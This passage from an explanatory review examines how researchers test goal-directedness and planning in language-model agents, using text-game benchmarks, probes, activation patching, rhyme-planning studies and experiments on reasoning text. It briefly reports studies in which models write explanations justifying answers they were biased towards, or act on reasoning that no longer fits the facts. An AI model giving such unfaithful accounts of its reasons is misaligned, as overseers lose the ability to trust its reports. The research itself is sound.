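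Around the end of July, the models' learning scores were indistinguishable from zero or negative. By October, Claude Opus 5.5 had gained five objectives from practice in one version of the test, and other frontier models had gained two or three. This is good evidence that the July scores did not reflect a permanent limit. Epoch AI attributes the improvement to better notes, but it also changed the test during those months.

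In July, Generality Labs, an outside auditor, criticised the agents for leaving contradictions in their notes and recording irrelevant anecdotes instead of long-term strategies. It suggested making them reorganise their notes regularly, but Epoch AI declined because it wanted to measure whether a model would do this unprompted. The learning scores therefore reflect what agents learn with little help, and they might learn more with a more elaborate scaffold.

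A person can be new to a game only once, so Epoch AI measured human learning by comparing players' first two playthroughs with their last two. The players knew that the early playthroughs didn't count and might have tried less hard in them, which would make their gains look larger. The human and AI learning scores are not directly comparable.

### What a score combines

Two agents can get the same score in a long game for different reasons. One may remember a published walkthrough, a step-by-step solution, but lose track of where it is. The other may have an accurate map and no idea how to solve the puzzles. Researchers can separate some of these causes by changing one part of the test at a time:

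| Possible cause of a high or low score | Change to the test |
|---|---|
| Finding a plan, as opposed to carrying it out | Play with and without the solution |
| Memory | Vary the notes and how much history the agent keeps |
| Map-making | Supply a full map, let the agent draw one, or offer neither |
| Knowledge of a walkthrough | Use an unpublished game, or change the facts of a known one |
| Scaffold | Run the same model in different scaffolds |
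| Learning during the test | Compare runs with and without practice |

These comparisons rarely isolate a single factor. A full map, for example, should remove the need to make one, but it also adds a lot of text. In Aiken's test, the models explored at similar rates when they drew their own maps but at very different rates when they had the full map. Aiken suspects that loading the whole map into the context caused the difference.

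Exposure to walkthroughs is especially hard to rule out. A model can know a solution and fail to apply it, so the low *Zork* scores don't support Gerrits's inference that the models had seen few or no walkthroughs. In one of Gerrits's runs, Claude wrote that the maze "has a specific solution" and then wandered through it. Aiken saw models enter a room where the noise is the puzzle and immediately type "echo", the correct answer, without working it out.

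To detect agents that are reciting a walkthrough, *zork-bench* can change the facts of the game. For example, a jewelled egg in a tree becomes a pot of gold under a mushroom, and an agent reciting the walkthrough would still look for the egg. In the three-room world, the equivalent would be to replace the key with a spoken password and see whether the agent still searched the kitchen table. Affine Layer instead gave every model the guide, which evens out what they know but doesn't test whether they can find the plan themselves.

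*GLM 5.2 playing text adventures* (2026) avoids *Zork* for this reason and uses newer, less famous games. Its scaffold secretly counts achievements and stops each attempt after about 15 cents' worth of text. GLM 5.2 earned 15% fewer achievements than Gemini 3 Flash. Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5.2 did considerably worse than either, mainly because they were more expensive and reached the spending limit sooner. The order might have been different with a limit on steps instead.

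The scaffold in that series of tests also helps the agent keep its goal. Entropic Thoughts explains that before each command, the model receives its previous reasoning and has to answer questions about its goals and unsolved puzzles. This is a sensible way to build a good player, but it makes the score poor evidence of whether the model would have kept track of its goals unaided.

Planning is easier to see in the order of an agent's actions than in its total score. Aiken gives the example of retrieving a platinum bar from the noisy room. An agent might leave its sword in the trophy case to lighten its load, go to the room, solve the puzzle and carry the bar back. These steps serve a common goal, unlike walking back and forth between two rooms. A memorised walkthrough could produce the same sequence, so the sequence is stronger evidence of planning in a game whose facts have changed. A poor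 result would still be ambiguous, because the agent might be unable to carry out one of the steps. Correcting for that requires a separate measure of its abilities.

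## Is the goal represented inside the network as well as in the text?

When the scaffold works as intended, it includes the goal in the text that the model receives at every step. Researchers can also look for the goal in the activations, the lists of numbers that the network computes for every token at each layer. They need a separate test to tell whether the agent acts on what they find there.

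### Probes and patches

Suppose the prompt puts the key either in the kitchen, east of the hall, or in the cellar, west of it, and a network turns the prompt into two numbers, $h_1$ and $h_2$. Both are 1 when the key is in the kitchen and −1 when it is in the cellar. The network types "go east" if $h_2$ is positive and "go west" if it is negative. It doesn't use $h_1$.

Suppose a researcher runs the network on many prompts and trains a probe to predict the key's location from $h_1$. The probe learns that a positive number means the kitchen, and it is right every time. $h_1$ therefore contains the key's location, but this information has no effect on what the agent does.

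*Activation patching* tests for such an effect. The researcher runs the network on both prompts and saves the activations, then runs the cellar prompt again with one number replaced by its value from the kitchen run:

| Run | $h_1$ | $h_2$ | Command |
|---|---|---|---|
| Key in the kitchen | 1 | 1 | go east |
| Key in the cellar | −1 | −1 | go west |
| Cellar, with $h_1$ from the kitchen run | 1 | −1 | go west |
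| Cellar, with $h_2$ from the kitchen run | −1 | 1 | go east |

The effect of a patch, as *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Understand Instructions?* (2026) defines it, is the change it makes to some score for the output:

$$\text{effect} = M_{\text{patched}} - M_{\text{unpatched}}.$$

Here both scores come from the cellar run, one with the patch and one without. If the score is the probability of "go east", the effect is 0 for $h_1$ and 1 for $h_2$.

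A patch that doesn't change the command is harder to interpret. If the network held three copies of the key's location and followed the majority, replacing any one of them would leave the command unchanged, even though the network was using all three.

### Early studies of state tracking

Early work tested whether a language model keeps track of the state of a world it reads about. In *Implicit Representations of Meaning in Neural Language Models*, Li, Nye and Andreas (2021) further trained two language models, BART and T5, on transcripts of random play in TextWorld and on Alchemy, a set of instructions for pouring, mixing and draining coloured liquids in beakers.

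In their main example, a chest contains only a key, and the text continues "You pick up the key". The chest is now empty, although no sentence says so. A linear probe read the activations at the words for an object and labelled statements about it, such as "the chest is empty", as true, false or unknown. The researchers counted how often the probe got everything right about an object (or a pair of objects), and how often it got the whole state right:

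| | TextWorld, objects | TextWorld, whole states | Alchemy, beakers | Alchemy, whole states |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probe on T5 | 96.9% | 53.8% | 75.5% | 14.3% |
| Probe on a network with random weights | 74.5% | 11.3% | 64.9% | 0.4% |
| Guessing the most common answer | 81.8% | 1.8% | 32.4% | 0% |

Guessing would give 81.8%, which makes the 96.9% less impressive. The scores for whole states are better evidence that the models had learned to track changes, though they also show how often the tracking failed. In TextWorld, a probe could read facts about one object almost as well from the words for a different object, so the information about an object was not stored only in the words for it.

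The researchers also tested whether the models used this information, but only in Alchemy. They wrote one text that emptied the first beaker and another that emptied the second. Then they replaced the first text's activations for the second beaker with those from the second text. Neither text described both beakers as empty, but 75.4% of the instructions that T5 wrote next made sense if both were. Without the swap, the figures for the two texts were 37.9% and 29.1%. *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models* (2024) calls this tentative evidence that a model can build an approximate representation of such a state from text alone. The result doesn't bear directly on goals, because these models were continuing a text and had no goal to achieve.

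In 2024, Li, Cao and Cheung, in *Do LLMs Build World Representations?*, studied which details a model keeps when it does have a task. The model had to move objects between containers until they matched a target arrangement. The researchers distinguished several ways of simplifying the world's state. The most detailed keeps everything needed to predict the result of any action. A coarser one keeps only how good each action is in the long run. The coarsest keeps only the best action, so it can merge two states $s_1$ and $s_2$ only if the optimal policy treats them alike:

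$$\phi(s_1) = \phi(s_2) \;\Rightarrow\; \pi^*(s_1) = \pi^*(s_2).$$

In the three-room world, an agent in the kitchen with the key should go west whether the study door is locked or open. The door still affects the long-run value of each action, because the agent is three actions from the goal if the door is locked and two if it is open. A network would therefore need to encode whether the door is locked if it kept these values, but not if it kept only the best action.

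Models that did well at the task mostly kept the two coarser, goal-oriented kinds of information. Some were stronger to begin with, and others improved with extra training, which raised Llama 2 13B from 3% to 88% on one version of the task. At the point where the model was about to write its answer, probes could recover which object to handle next and which direction to go, but not the full layout of objects. The layout was still available in the activations at the words for the objects.

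This comes closer to representing a goal than state tracking does, because what the network kept depended on what the task required. But any network that computes the right next move has to represent that move somewhere. Finding the move inside the network shows that it solved the task, which the researchers could already see from its answers.

### A decoded map of the grid

Arghal and colleagues looked for the goal's location in the activations of GPT-OSS-20B at layers 7, 15 and 23, using their plain navigation task, without keys or doors. They read the activations at the last three tokens before the model began to reason and at the corresponding tokens after it had finished. These tokens only mark where one chat message ends and the next begins, so any information about the grid in their activations must come from earlier in the text.

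The probe received the activations and the coordinates of one cell, and labelled the cell as agent, goal, wall, open floor or padding (for positions outside a small grid). The researchers repeated this for every cell and combined the labels into what they call a cognitive map. A probe with one hidden layer labelled about 70% of cells correctly across all grid sizes. On 11 × 11 grids it labelled 75.7% correctly, compared with 39.1% for a linear probe.

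Arghal and colleagues conclude that the network encodes the grid in a non-linear way, but their comparison of linear and non-linear probes puts the linear probe at somewhat of a disadvantage. To recognise the goal, a probe has to check whether the coordinates it receives match a location in the activations. A linear probe can only weight its inputs and add them up, so it is poor at matching and could fail even if the network stored the goal's coordinates in a very simple form. When the researchers trained both kinds of probe to predict the distance to the goal, the linear one did nearly as well. Before reasoning, its average error was 3.4 steps, compared with 3.2 for the non-linear probe.

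The decoded map was blurred. Depending on the grid's size, the probe found 83% to 99% of the true goal cells and 72% to 100% of the agent cells, but it often gave neighbouring cells the same label. If a probe labels five cells as the goal and only one is correct, it has found the goal but mislabelled the other four. The cell the probe rated most likely was less than two steps from the right one on average, even on 15 × 15 grids. The probe was worse at finding walls.

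These location errors are more informative than the overall accuracy, because a probe could label some cells correctly from their coordinates alone. Walls surround the sample grids, so this applies to all the outer cells, which make up 40 of the 121 on an 11 × 11 grid. Training a probe on coordinates without activations would show how much of the 75.7% comes from such regularities in the layout.

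Accuracy fell from 75% before the model reasoned to 60% afterwards, and the goal and the agent both became harder to find. Arghal and colleagues suggest that the network moves from representing the grid to choosing its next action. However, the non-linear probe's average error for the distance to the goal fell slightly, from 3.2 to 2.7 steps. The model may also rely on its reasoning text for some of the information in the map. Once it has written that the goal is three rows up, it can reread that sentence and has less need to represent the location at later tokens.

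### Do the agent's mistakes fit the map?

An agent whose internal map puts the goal one column too far to the right may walk past the correct turning, a mistake that makes sense given that map. To see how often this happened, Arghal and colleagues computed the best moves on the decoded map, using the most likely cell for the agent and for the goal. On average, 57.9% of the moves that were wrong on the real grid were right on the decoded map. They conclude that many failures came from an inaccurate representation of the grid, not from a lack of goal-directedness.

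The paper also reports the reverse figure, the share of moves that were wrong on the decoded map but right on the real grid. Together, the two imply this breakdown of all the agent's moves:

| The move was right on | 7 × 7 grids | 15 × 15 grids |
|---|---|---|
| Both | 88.7% | 65.6% |
| The real grid only | 8.6% | 13.1% |
| The decoded map only | 1.3% | 12.8% |
| Neither | 1.4% | 8.5% |

If the agent steered by the decoded map, it should follow that map where it disagrees with the real grid. In those cases, the agent followed the real grid more than six times as often as the map on the small grids, and followed each about equally often on the large ones. Averaged over the five grid sizes, 86.9% of moves were right on the real grid and 82.5% on the decoded map. The map is therefore at best an imperfect copy of whatever the agent was using. The real grid was also still in the prompt, so the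 model could consult it directly.

Arghal and colleagues attribute the lower figure to the blur in the decoded maps, which they had removed by choosing one cell for the goal and one for the agent. When they allowed several candidate cells for each, the agent's moves fitted the decoded maps better than they fitted the real grid. This is consistent with the agent acting on a vague idea of where things were. But some of the improvement is automatic, because allowing more candidate cells makes more moves count as right.

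Some of the 57.9% could also be coincidence. A wrong move can easily be right on an inaccurate map, since in open space two of the four directions are often equally good. The researchers could estimate how often this happens by checking the agent's mistakes against false maps with errors of the same size, made for example by shifting the goal two cells in a random direction. If nearly as many mistakes were right on those maps, the decoded map would explain little about why the agent went wrong.

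### What patching changed

Arghal and colleagues also ran preliminary patching experiments. They made pairs of 7 × 7 grids that differed in the position of either the agent or the goal, and kept only pairs in which the two grids had no best move in common and the agent chose correctly in both. They then copied activations from one run into the other, trying this at the tokens for the whole grid, at those for the changed cells only, and at the two places they had probed.

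Patching the activations in a single layer never changed the agent's move, in 456 attempts at layers 7, 15 and 23. Patching all layers at once did change it, but only at the grid's tokens or at the token immediately before the action. In a control test with pairs of grids that called for the same move, the agent's choice stayed the same in all 144 cases, so the patches were not just disrupting the network.

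The researchers conclude that the information behind the action is spread across layers. That would explain the failures, just as the three copies did in the invented network. Earlier layers may have passed information about the original grid to other tokens before the patch takes effect. The places where the probes worked may also be poor places to intervene, since the model may have written out its move by the end of the reasoning.

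The successful patches do not show that the decoded map guides the agent, because both should change the move even in a network with no separate representation of where the goal was. Replacing everything the network has computed at the grid's tokens is close to giving it the other grid as input. Replacing every layer at the token before the action includes replacing the last layer, from which the model directly computes the next token.

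### A stored location or a goal?

The prompt marked the goal with a G at known coordinates, which gave the probe an easy source of information. A model that had to describe the grid or count its open cells might represent the same location in its activations without using it as a goal.

The probe found the goal and the agent more reliably than the walls, which counts somewhat against this because it could mean the network kept the information that mattered most. But each grid has only one G and one A, which may make them easier to track than dozens of identical hash signs. Relevance to the task also doesn't explain the difference very well, because the agent needs to know where the walls are to plan a route.

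The experiment also could not have detected whether the network represents the aim of reaching G. A probe can only learn to read what varies between its training examples, and every prompt in the navigation task gave the same instruction, to reach G in as few steps as possible. The probe could still learn where G was, because that did vary.

Andreas (2022), in *Language Models as Agent Models*, defines a belief as a part of a system's internal state that has high mutual information with what the system has observed, so knowing one tells you a lot about the other. A desire is independent of those observations but has high mutual information with the system's actions. On these definitions, the decoded location of G is more like a belief than a desire, because it changes whenever the grid changes.

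The definition needs adjusting for language-model agents, because the instruction, like the description of the world, reaches them as text and so is one of their observations. A reasonable version would treat the two separately. The part of the network's state that corresponds to the goal should then change when the instruction changes, stay the same when only the grid changes, and affect where the agent goes.

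This suggests three experiments:

- **Change the instruction but not the grid.** The researchers could tell the agent to reach the key in one run, to reach G in another, and to stay away from G in a third. Probes could then look for activations that depend on the instruction and not only on where the letters are.
- **Move the decoded goal.** They could edit the activations until the probe reports a different location, and leave the text alone. The agent should walk to the new location from several starting points and go around walls to get there. A single changed move would not be enough, because the edit might only have made "right" more likely.
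- **Transfer the aim to another grid.** They could take the activations that distinguish "reach the key" from "reach G" and put them into a run on a new grid, where the key is somewhere else. If the agent then went to the key, those activations would carry what to reach, and not merely a place or a direction.

If moving the decoded goal redirected the agent, that would show that the agent steers by the location the decoded goal represents. Successfully transferring the aim would come closer to showing that the network has a goal, meaning something that selects which location to steer by. Activations alone don't settle the philosophical question of whether even that would be enough to attribute a desire or an intention.

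### Attempts to move the goal

Researchers have decoded a goal inside a simpler network, which is not a language model, and moved it. In *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network*, Mini, Grietzer and colleagues (2023) studied a network that sees a picture of a maze and has learned by trial and error to reach a piece of cheese. About halfway through the network, the activations form 128 small grids, called channels, 11 of which have high values at the cheese's position.

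The researchers set one of 32,768 activations, corresponding to another part of the maze, to a high value. The network often went there and ignored the real cheese. They also patched all 11 channels with activations from other mazes and checked the network's preferred move at a junction where it had to choose between the cheese and the maze's top-right corner. In 200 mazes, patching changed the preferred move 40% of the time when the other maze had its cheese in a different place, and 11% of the time when the cheese was in the same place. The difference shows that the cheese's location has an effect beyond any general disruption from patching.

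The edits gave only partial control. Moving the cheese itself redirected the network more reliably than any edit did, so other parts of the network probably track the cheese as well. The network also sometimes ignored the cheese and went to the top-right corner, because the cheese had always been near that corner during training, and it sometimes ignored edited locations too. A network can therefore encode where the cheese is and still go somewhere else, and this one is simple enough for researchers to observe both the encoding and the behavior.

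Experiments on language models in 2026 had much weaker results. *The belief-action gap in language model agents* (Okcu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) followed up the study by Arghal and colleagues, using the same model on a single 9 × 9 grid with a key and a door. Before the model reasoned, probes identified with 100% accuracy whether the agent had the key and whether the door was open. After it reasoned, accuracy fell to about 89%. The first fact was stated in the prompt and the second was visible in the grid, so the perfect score is not surprising.

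They then tried to control the agent's move by editing the activations of up to 12 tokens at the end of the reasoning so far:

| Edit | How often the agent chose the intended move |
|---|---|
| Adding a direction associated with that move | 3.6% |
| Adding a random direction of the same size | 3.6% |
| Replacing a small part of the activations with those from another run | 0% |
| Replacing all the activations of those tokens | 20.8% |

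Changing the reasoning text worked much better. The researchers combined the prompt from one decision with part of the reasoning from another, in which the agent had moved in a different direction. When made to choose immediately, the model gave the move from the borrowed reasoning an average probability of 60% to 67%, and the move from the original decision 13% to 17%. The researchers also tried adding a single sentence saying that the model's second choice was correct. This always switched the model to that move when the probability of the move it would eventually have made was still below 70%, and did so in 62.5% of cases when that probability was at least 95%. A neutral sentence changed the choice in only 9.6% of cases.

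This is strong evidence that the agent's next move depends on its reasoning text. It is not evidence about a goal inside the network, because a sentence that names a move can redirect the agent without changing where it is trying to go. The failed edits don't show whether the network represents a goal either. They targeted the next move, and the goal was always in the same cell of an unchanging grid, so no probe could learn to track it. Okcu and colleagues also caution that their negative results apply only to the layers and kinds of edit they tested.

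Their study does give examples of the agent not acting on information it had available. In three cases, the agent tried to walk into a wall, although when the researchers asked the model, it correctly answered that the way was blocked. They asked in a separate run, however, so the model may have worked out the answer only then. In another test, on a grid with four rooms, they trained a simple model to predict moves from the network's activations. It predicted the agent's actual moves 45.4% of the time and the best moves 96.0% of the time. This suggests that the network had better information than it used, but the gap may be partly because the best moves follow a fixed rule, while the agent's moves were partly random and therefore harder to predict.

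Other kinds of agent show a similar pattern. *Why Do LLMs Struggle in Strategic Play?* (2026) used probes to find how language models represented hidden features of strategic games, including a form of poker, and then pushed the activations in the directions the probes had found. This had only a weak effect on the models' moves. In a preliminary test on a robot-control model, *STAGE* (2026) took activations from runs with a different target object and patched them into 100 of the original runs. On average, this did not bring the robot's actions closer to those for the other target.

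None of these experiments changed the decoded location of a goal in a language-model agent and then checked where the agent went. One obstacle is that the prompt still contains the real goal, so the model can read it there instead of using the edited location. Researchers could prevent this by blocking later tokens from attending to the grid in the prompt once the network has processed it. If the agent still reached the goal, it would have to be using information held elsewhere, and editing that information would be a much fairer test.

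## Does the model plan several steps ahead before it acts?

An agent can follow a good route without having planned it. Take the small key-and-door grid again:

```
# # # # #
# A _ K #
# # D # #
# _ _ G #
# # # # #
```

The shortest solution is right, right, left, down, down, right. The agent collects the key, turns back, goes through the door and walks to the goal. At least three different processes could produce these six moves:

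- **A written plan.** The agent writes the route in its reasoning text ("get the key, go back, down through the door, then right") and follows what it has written.
- **A latent plan.** The agent writes nothing of the kind, but before it moves, its activations already represent later steps, such as turning back after the key.
- **Stepwise choice.** The agent can pick a good next move from any position. When it chooses its first "right", nothing in its text or its activations stands for the "down" that comes fourth.

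An agent in the three-room world could reach the study by looking up each action in the optimal policy. It would choose one step at a time, without ever representing a sequence of actions.

An agent can also combine these processes. It might write down its sub-goals but choose individual moves one at a time, or make a new plan at every step. In the experiments by Okcu and colleagues, the prompt left out all earlier states and actions, so any plan behind the first move was lost by the second unless the model worked it out again.

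### Decoding ten moves at once

Arghal and colleagues also looked for a latent plan in their plain navigation task. They trained a small network to predict the agent's first ten moves from GPT-OSS-20B's activations just before or at the end of its reasoning. They trained this *plan decoder* on 3,000 runs and tested it on 300 others.

The decoder predicts all ten moves at once. If it predicted them one by one, it could base later predictions on earlier ones. After predicting "right, right", it might add another "right" just because routes often run straight, and it would seem to have found a plan that the activations didn't contain.

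The score for a length $N$ is the share of runs in which the first $N$ predicted moves $\hat a$ all match the agent's actual moves $a$:

$$\text{score}(N) = \Pr[\hat a_1 = a_1, \dots, \hat a_N = a_N].$$

The best decoder got the first move right in 41.5% of runs using activations from before the reasoning, and in 66.5% using activations from after it. The later activations also gave better results for sequences of up to four moves. For sequences of five or more moves, the earlier activations gave better results, with 7.3% of five-move sequences entirely right. These results fit Arghal and colleagues' view that reasoning shifts the network towards the next move.

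Random guessing among four directions would score $0.25^N$, or about 0.1% for five moves, so 7.3% is some 75 times better than chance. But this is a weak baseline, because agents don't change direction at random. A fairer one would exploit the straight lines in most routes. The agent has not moved yet, so it has no last direction to repeat, but a baseline could guess the first move and then repeat that guess. If the guess is right with probability $q$, and the agent keeps its direction with probability $p$ at each later step, the baseline scores

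$$q \times p^{N-1}.$$

Suppose the first guess is as good as the decoder's, so that $q = 0.415$, and the agent keeps its direction 65% of the time:

| Moves that must all be right | Decoder, before reasoning | Random guessing | First guess repeated |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 41.5% | 25% | 41.5% |
| 5 | 7.3% | 0.1% | 7.4% |
| 6 | 5.0% | 0.02% | 4.8% |
| 7 | 3.8% | 0.006% | 3.1% |

The decoder's scores are therefore about what we would expect if the activations contained information about only the next move and the agent turned roughly one time in three. Predicting all ten moves at once doesn't rule this out, because the decoder can still base every prediction on the signal for the first move, even though it can't base one prediction on another.

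The 65% figure was invented to fit, and the agent may have turned more often. Researchers could count the turns, or score the decoder only on sequences that contain a turn. On the key-and-door grid, for example, repeating the first move would fail at the third step, where the agent has to turn back.

The scores could also understate what the network plans. The agent reasons again before every move, and this reasoning is partly random, so it may depart from a plan it had at the start. The decoder also misses information that is in the network. Okcu and colleagues tested the same model on a different grid and made the model choose a move at the end of its reasoning. The choice always matched the move it made. The next move therefore seems to be settled by then, yet the decoder got it wrong a third of the time.

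The decoder might also compute the route itself from the positions of the agent and the goal in the activations. Arghal and colleagues compared decoders with one, two and four layers, expecting a larger one to do better if this were happening. The two-layer decoder did best overall, which is evidence against this explanation but not conclusive, since a larger decoder can also do worse by overfitting its 3,000 training runs.

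### Looking ahead without a route

A network can take the future into account by representing the long-run value of each possible action, without representing a sequence of steps. On the key-and-door grid, moving right at the start leaves five moves to the goal, while walking into a wall leaves six. An agent that had only these numbers for every position could take the shortest route by always choosing the action that leaves the fewest moves.

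Luo, Pan and colleagues (2026), in *Represented but Not Used*, found information about the distance to a goal in three models, including GPT-OSS-20B. Their agent had to cross a 5 × 5 grid and could see only the four neighbouring squares, but it remembered those it had already seen. A linear probe on the last token of the prompt estimated how far the goal would be after each possible move, given what the agent had seen so far. The probe ranked the moves well even where an obstacle forced a detour, so it was measuring more than straight-line distance.

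The agents often ignored this information. In 34% to 58% of positions, depending on the model, the probe picked the best move and the agent did not. The reverse happened in less than 2%. In many runs, the agent looped back and forth between two actions.

To test whether the values could influence the choice, Luo and colleagues first pushed the activations in the direction the probe had learned to read. The effects were small and inconsistent. They then measured how the activations change when a square switches between free and blocked, and based the edit on those changes. This shifted the agent's preferences more reliably, particularly in the later layers. In an online-shopping task, a controller that combined the probe with such edits raised Qwen2.5-32B's average reward from 0.358 to 0.452.

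This is better causal evidence than the plan decoder provides, but for a different ability. An agent can judge which move is better and act on that judgment without representing the moves that follow.

### Preparing for a rhyme

Some of the clearest evidence that a network prepares for what it will write later comes from rhyming couplets, where the second line has to lead up to the rhyme at its end.

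Hanna and Ameisen (2026), in *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale*, count a model as planning only if its representation of a future word has two effects. The representation must cause the model to write that word later (*forward planning*) and to write earlier words that prepare for it (*backward planning*). They argue that decoding the future word from the activations is not enough to show planning. A probe could predict the later output of a model that always writes 0, 2, 4, 6 and so on, even though that model would have no need to plan. By this standard, a representation of the open door on the grid would count as part of a plan only if it led the agent both to fetch the key first and to go through the door later.

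In 2025, researchers at Anthropic reported a case that meets both conditions. They gave Claude 3.5 Haiku the line "He saw a carrot and had to grab it", and it continued, "His hunger was like a starving rabbit". *Features* for "rabbit" and "habit" were active at the line break, before the model had written any of the second line. A feature is a pattern in the activations that corresponds to a recognisable concept. When the researchers suppressed the "rabbit" features, the model wrote, "His hunger was a powerful habit", so the words before the rhyme changed as well as the rhyme itself.

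The researchers injected features for "rabbit" or "green" at the line break in a random sample of 25 poems, and the model ended the next line with that word 70% of the time. But they found features for planned words in only about half the poems they studied. Their tools may have missed such features in the other poems, or the model may not always plan.

### Do other models do the same?

Hanna and Ameisen first tested Qwen3 models with 0.6 to 14 billion parameters on a simpler task. To complete "Someone who handles financial records is", a model has to choose "an" before it writes "accountant". The largest model usually got "an" right, while the two smallest always chose "a". Switching off the features for the planned word made "an" less likely. When a model had wrongly chosen "a", making those features five times stronger often corrected it. The models were therefore using the upcoming noun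 to choose the article, but this is planning only one word ahead.

The results for couplets were weaker. At the end of the first line, the researchers suppressed the features for the original rhyme and added those for another. The largest models then used the new rhyme about 40% of the time, which is evidence of forward planning. But the words they wrote before the new rhyme did not make it any easier to reach, so there was little sign of backward planning.

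*What's the Plan?* (Maar, Paperno and colleagues, 2026) draws a much stronger conclusion from 23 models with 1 to 32 billion parameters, calling implicit planning a universal mechanism that is already present at one billion parameters. The researchers took the average activations at the end of lines with a target rhyme, subtracted the average for another rhyme, and added the difference to the activations at a single token. In most models, this produced the target rhyme about as often as the model normally rhymed. To test for backward planning, they deleted the first line and the last word of the second, then asked the model to fill in the missing word. It chose a word with the intended rhyme more often than chance, which suggests that the rhyme had influenced the earlier words in the line.

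Ma and Rui (2026), in *Where's the Plan?*, looked for where 14 models with up to 70 billion parameters store and use rhyme information. In the largest model of each of three families, a probe could read the coming rhyme at the line break. The researchers then replaced the activations there with those from a line with a different rhyme. In Gemma-3-27B, this produced the other rhyme in up to 63% of attempts, and most of the effect came from five attention heads, components that move information between tokens. In every other model, the replacement had almost no effect. These models relied on the last word of the first line throughout, even when the line break contained the same information.

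The results conflict less than the conclusions do. Maar and colleagues' edits at the last word of the first line worked in every model, but their edits at the line break had a marked effect only in Gemma-3-27B and Gemma-2-9B. This fits Ma and Rui's findings. The effect at the last word may not show planning, because editing the activations for "brick" until they resemble those for "pain" is close to changing the prompt. A model that generated the second line without planning and used the first line's last word only when choosing the rhyme would respond in the same way.

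The gap-filling test is better evidence, since pure improvisation would not lead up to a particular rhyme. But it doesn't show how early the preparation begins, and a few words of preparation could be enough to pass. When Maar and colleagues examined Gemma-2-9B more closely, the attention heads that carried the rhyme mattered mostly towards the end of the line. Hanna and Ameisen also found that larger models sometimes prepared a short phrase, such as "in the night".

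Most of these open-weight models therefore seem to prepare at most a few words ahead, and only a few clearly use a plan made before the line begins. Larger models may do better, since Hanna and Ameisen found that both forms of planning improve with size. Planning a route is very different from choosing a rhyme, though, because a route through a maze may take many steps to find, while a rhyme is a single word that the model can choose at once.

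### Working out the plan in text

An agent that reasons before it acts can plan in writing. In *How Far Ahead Do LLMs Plan?*, Xu, Yu and colleagues (2026) tested how early in a model's reasoning its final answer can be predicted from its activations. They trained probes on the activations at each point in the reasoning, on twelve kinds of task.

In one task, the model had to determine whether a digit appears an even or odd number of times in a list. The probe was no better than chance until the model had counted the last digit, and then it was right more than 90% of the time. In another task, the model had to determine whether arrows connected two points, and the answer became readable only when the model had traced the whole path or loop. On easier tasks, the early activations gave a rough hint of the answer, but the prediction became stable only near the end.

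This is compatible with the rhyme studies. A network can choose "rabbit" in a single pass, but Xu and colleagues found that without written reasoning, their models were close to chance at the counting task. Finding a route through a maze is more like tracing the arrows than choosing a rhyme. If the result also holds for mazes, the agent may have no complete route through a difficult maze until it has written one, which would help to explain why the plan decoder recovered so few long sequences.

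### Does the written plan drive the action?

In their grid experiments, Okcu and colleagues found that borrowed reasoning text usually redirected the agent. They also studied when the agent makes its choice by interrupting its reasoning at many points, making it choose a move immediately, and recording how likely each move was.

The probability of the move the model would eventually make rose from 35% in the first tenth of its reasoning to 92% in the final quarter. Its preferred move changed six times on average before settling, typically about halfway through the reasoning. When the model explicitly announced a decision in the text, its preference had almost always settled already, a median of 523 tokens earlier. A sentence such as "I'll go right" therefore tends to come after the choice, but the reasoning before that sentence may still have produced the choice.

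Mouseli and Moayedi (2026), in *Computation, Not Memory*, tested this with an agent that has to archive every unlocked log file without touching a locked one. The environment sometimes reports that a file's lock has switched, but not whether the file is now locked, so the agent has to work this out from the history. In the three-room world, this would be like reading "Someone has turned the lock on the study door" and having to remember whether the door was locked before.

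Qwen3-8B targeted locked files in 22.8% of its attempts to move or delete a file when it acted without reasoning, and in about 2% when it reasoned. To find out what made the difference, the researchers took 400 saved situations for each of two models and changed the text just before the command. The table shows how often an attempt targeted a locked file:

| Text before the command | Qwen3-8B | Qwen3.5-9B |
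|---|---|---|
| None | 48.8% | 40.4% |
| Dots, one for each token of the original reasoning | 46.6% | 39.6% |
| Reasoning from another run | 82.1% | 40.0% |
| A correct table of the locks and locations | 31.7% | 15.6% |
| The model's own reasoning | 5.8% | 4.3% |

The figures are uncertain because each comes from only 25 to 128 attempts, but the advantage of the model's own reasoning is large. Extra tokens alone did not help, so the content of the reasoning mattered. Even a correct description of the world helped much less than the reasoning did. Both models often moved files that the table they were given listed as locked. The reasoning seems to have helped partly by connecting the facts to a decision.

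Mouseli and Moayedi then made the reasoning contradict the history. They created pairs of histories that differed only in whether one file was locked at the start, and swapped the reasoning between them. With the original reasoning, Qwen3-8B never moved the locked file in 114 pairs. With the reasoning written for the unlocked version, it moved the locked file in 43 pairs, compared with 45 when the file really was unlocked. Qwen3.5-9B showed the same pattern.

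When the lock had switched once since the start, Qwen3-8B still followed the swapped-in reasoning, but the swap had little effect on Qwen3.5-9B. In these cases, Qwen3.5-9B rarely moved the file even when the file was unlocked and the reasoning was the model's own, so a swap had less behaviour to change.

When the researchers changed only the sentences in the reasoning that said whether the file was locked, the agent's action changed in just one pair. The agent apparently followed the reasoning's conclusion even when the stated facts no longer supported it.

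Reasoning text can thus drive an action without accurately explaining why the model chose it. Maar and colleagues cite earlier experiments in which researchers biased models towards wrong answers, and the models often wrote explanations justifying those answers. In such cases, the model may write the explanation to lead up to the answer, as it writes a line to lead up to the planned rhyme.

### From the next action to a longer plan

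These experiments on agents measured only how the text affected the next action. An agent could pass them all by writing "go east" and then going east. To show that an agent follows a longer written plan, researchers would need to change a later step and check whether the agent acts differently when it reaches that step. In the three-room world, they could replace "return to the hall and unlock the door" with "return to the hall and wait". An agent that follows the plan should still fetch the key and then stop at the door.

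Mouseli and Moayedi's results suggest that an agent may rely little on old reasoning if it reasons again at each step. In eight-turn episodes, deleting all earlier reasoning from the prompt raised Qwen3-8B's share of attempts on locked files by only half a percentage point. Old reasoning mattered more in sixteen-turn episodes, where keeping it reduced that share from 4.6% to 1.7%.

An agent's earlier notes can also become misleading when the world changes. In 75 cases, the agent had correctly noted that a file was unlocked, and a message in the environment then showed that the file's lock had switched. When Qwen3-8B acted without reasoning again, it moved the newly locked file 10 times if the researchers had deleted its notes and 31 times if they had kept them. When it kept the notes but reasoned again before acting, it made the mistake 21 times.

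## How can a test tell pursuit of a goal from skill or habit?

A success rate doesn't show why an agent succeeds or fails. An agent that never gets into the study may lack the ability or may not be trying, and one that always gets in may be pursuing the goal or repeating memorised commands. Psychologists were separating goals from habits in animals long before language models existed, and AI researchers have more recently tried to separate an agent's effort from its ability.

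### Making the reward worthless

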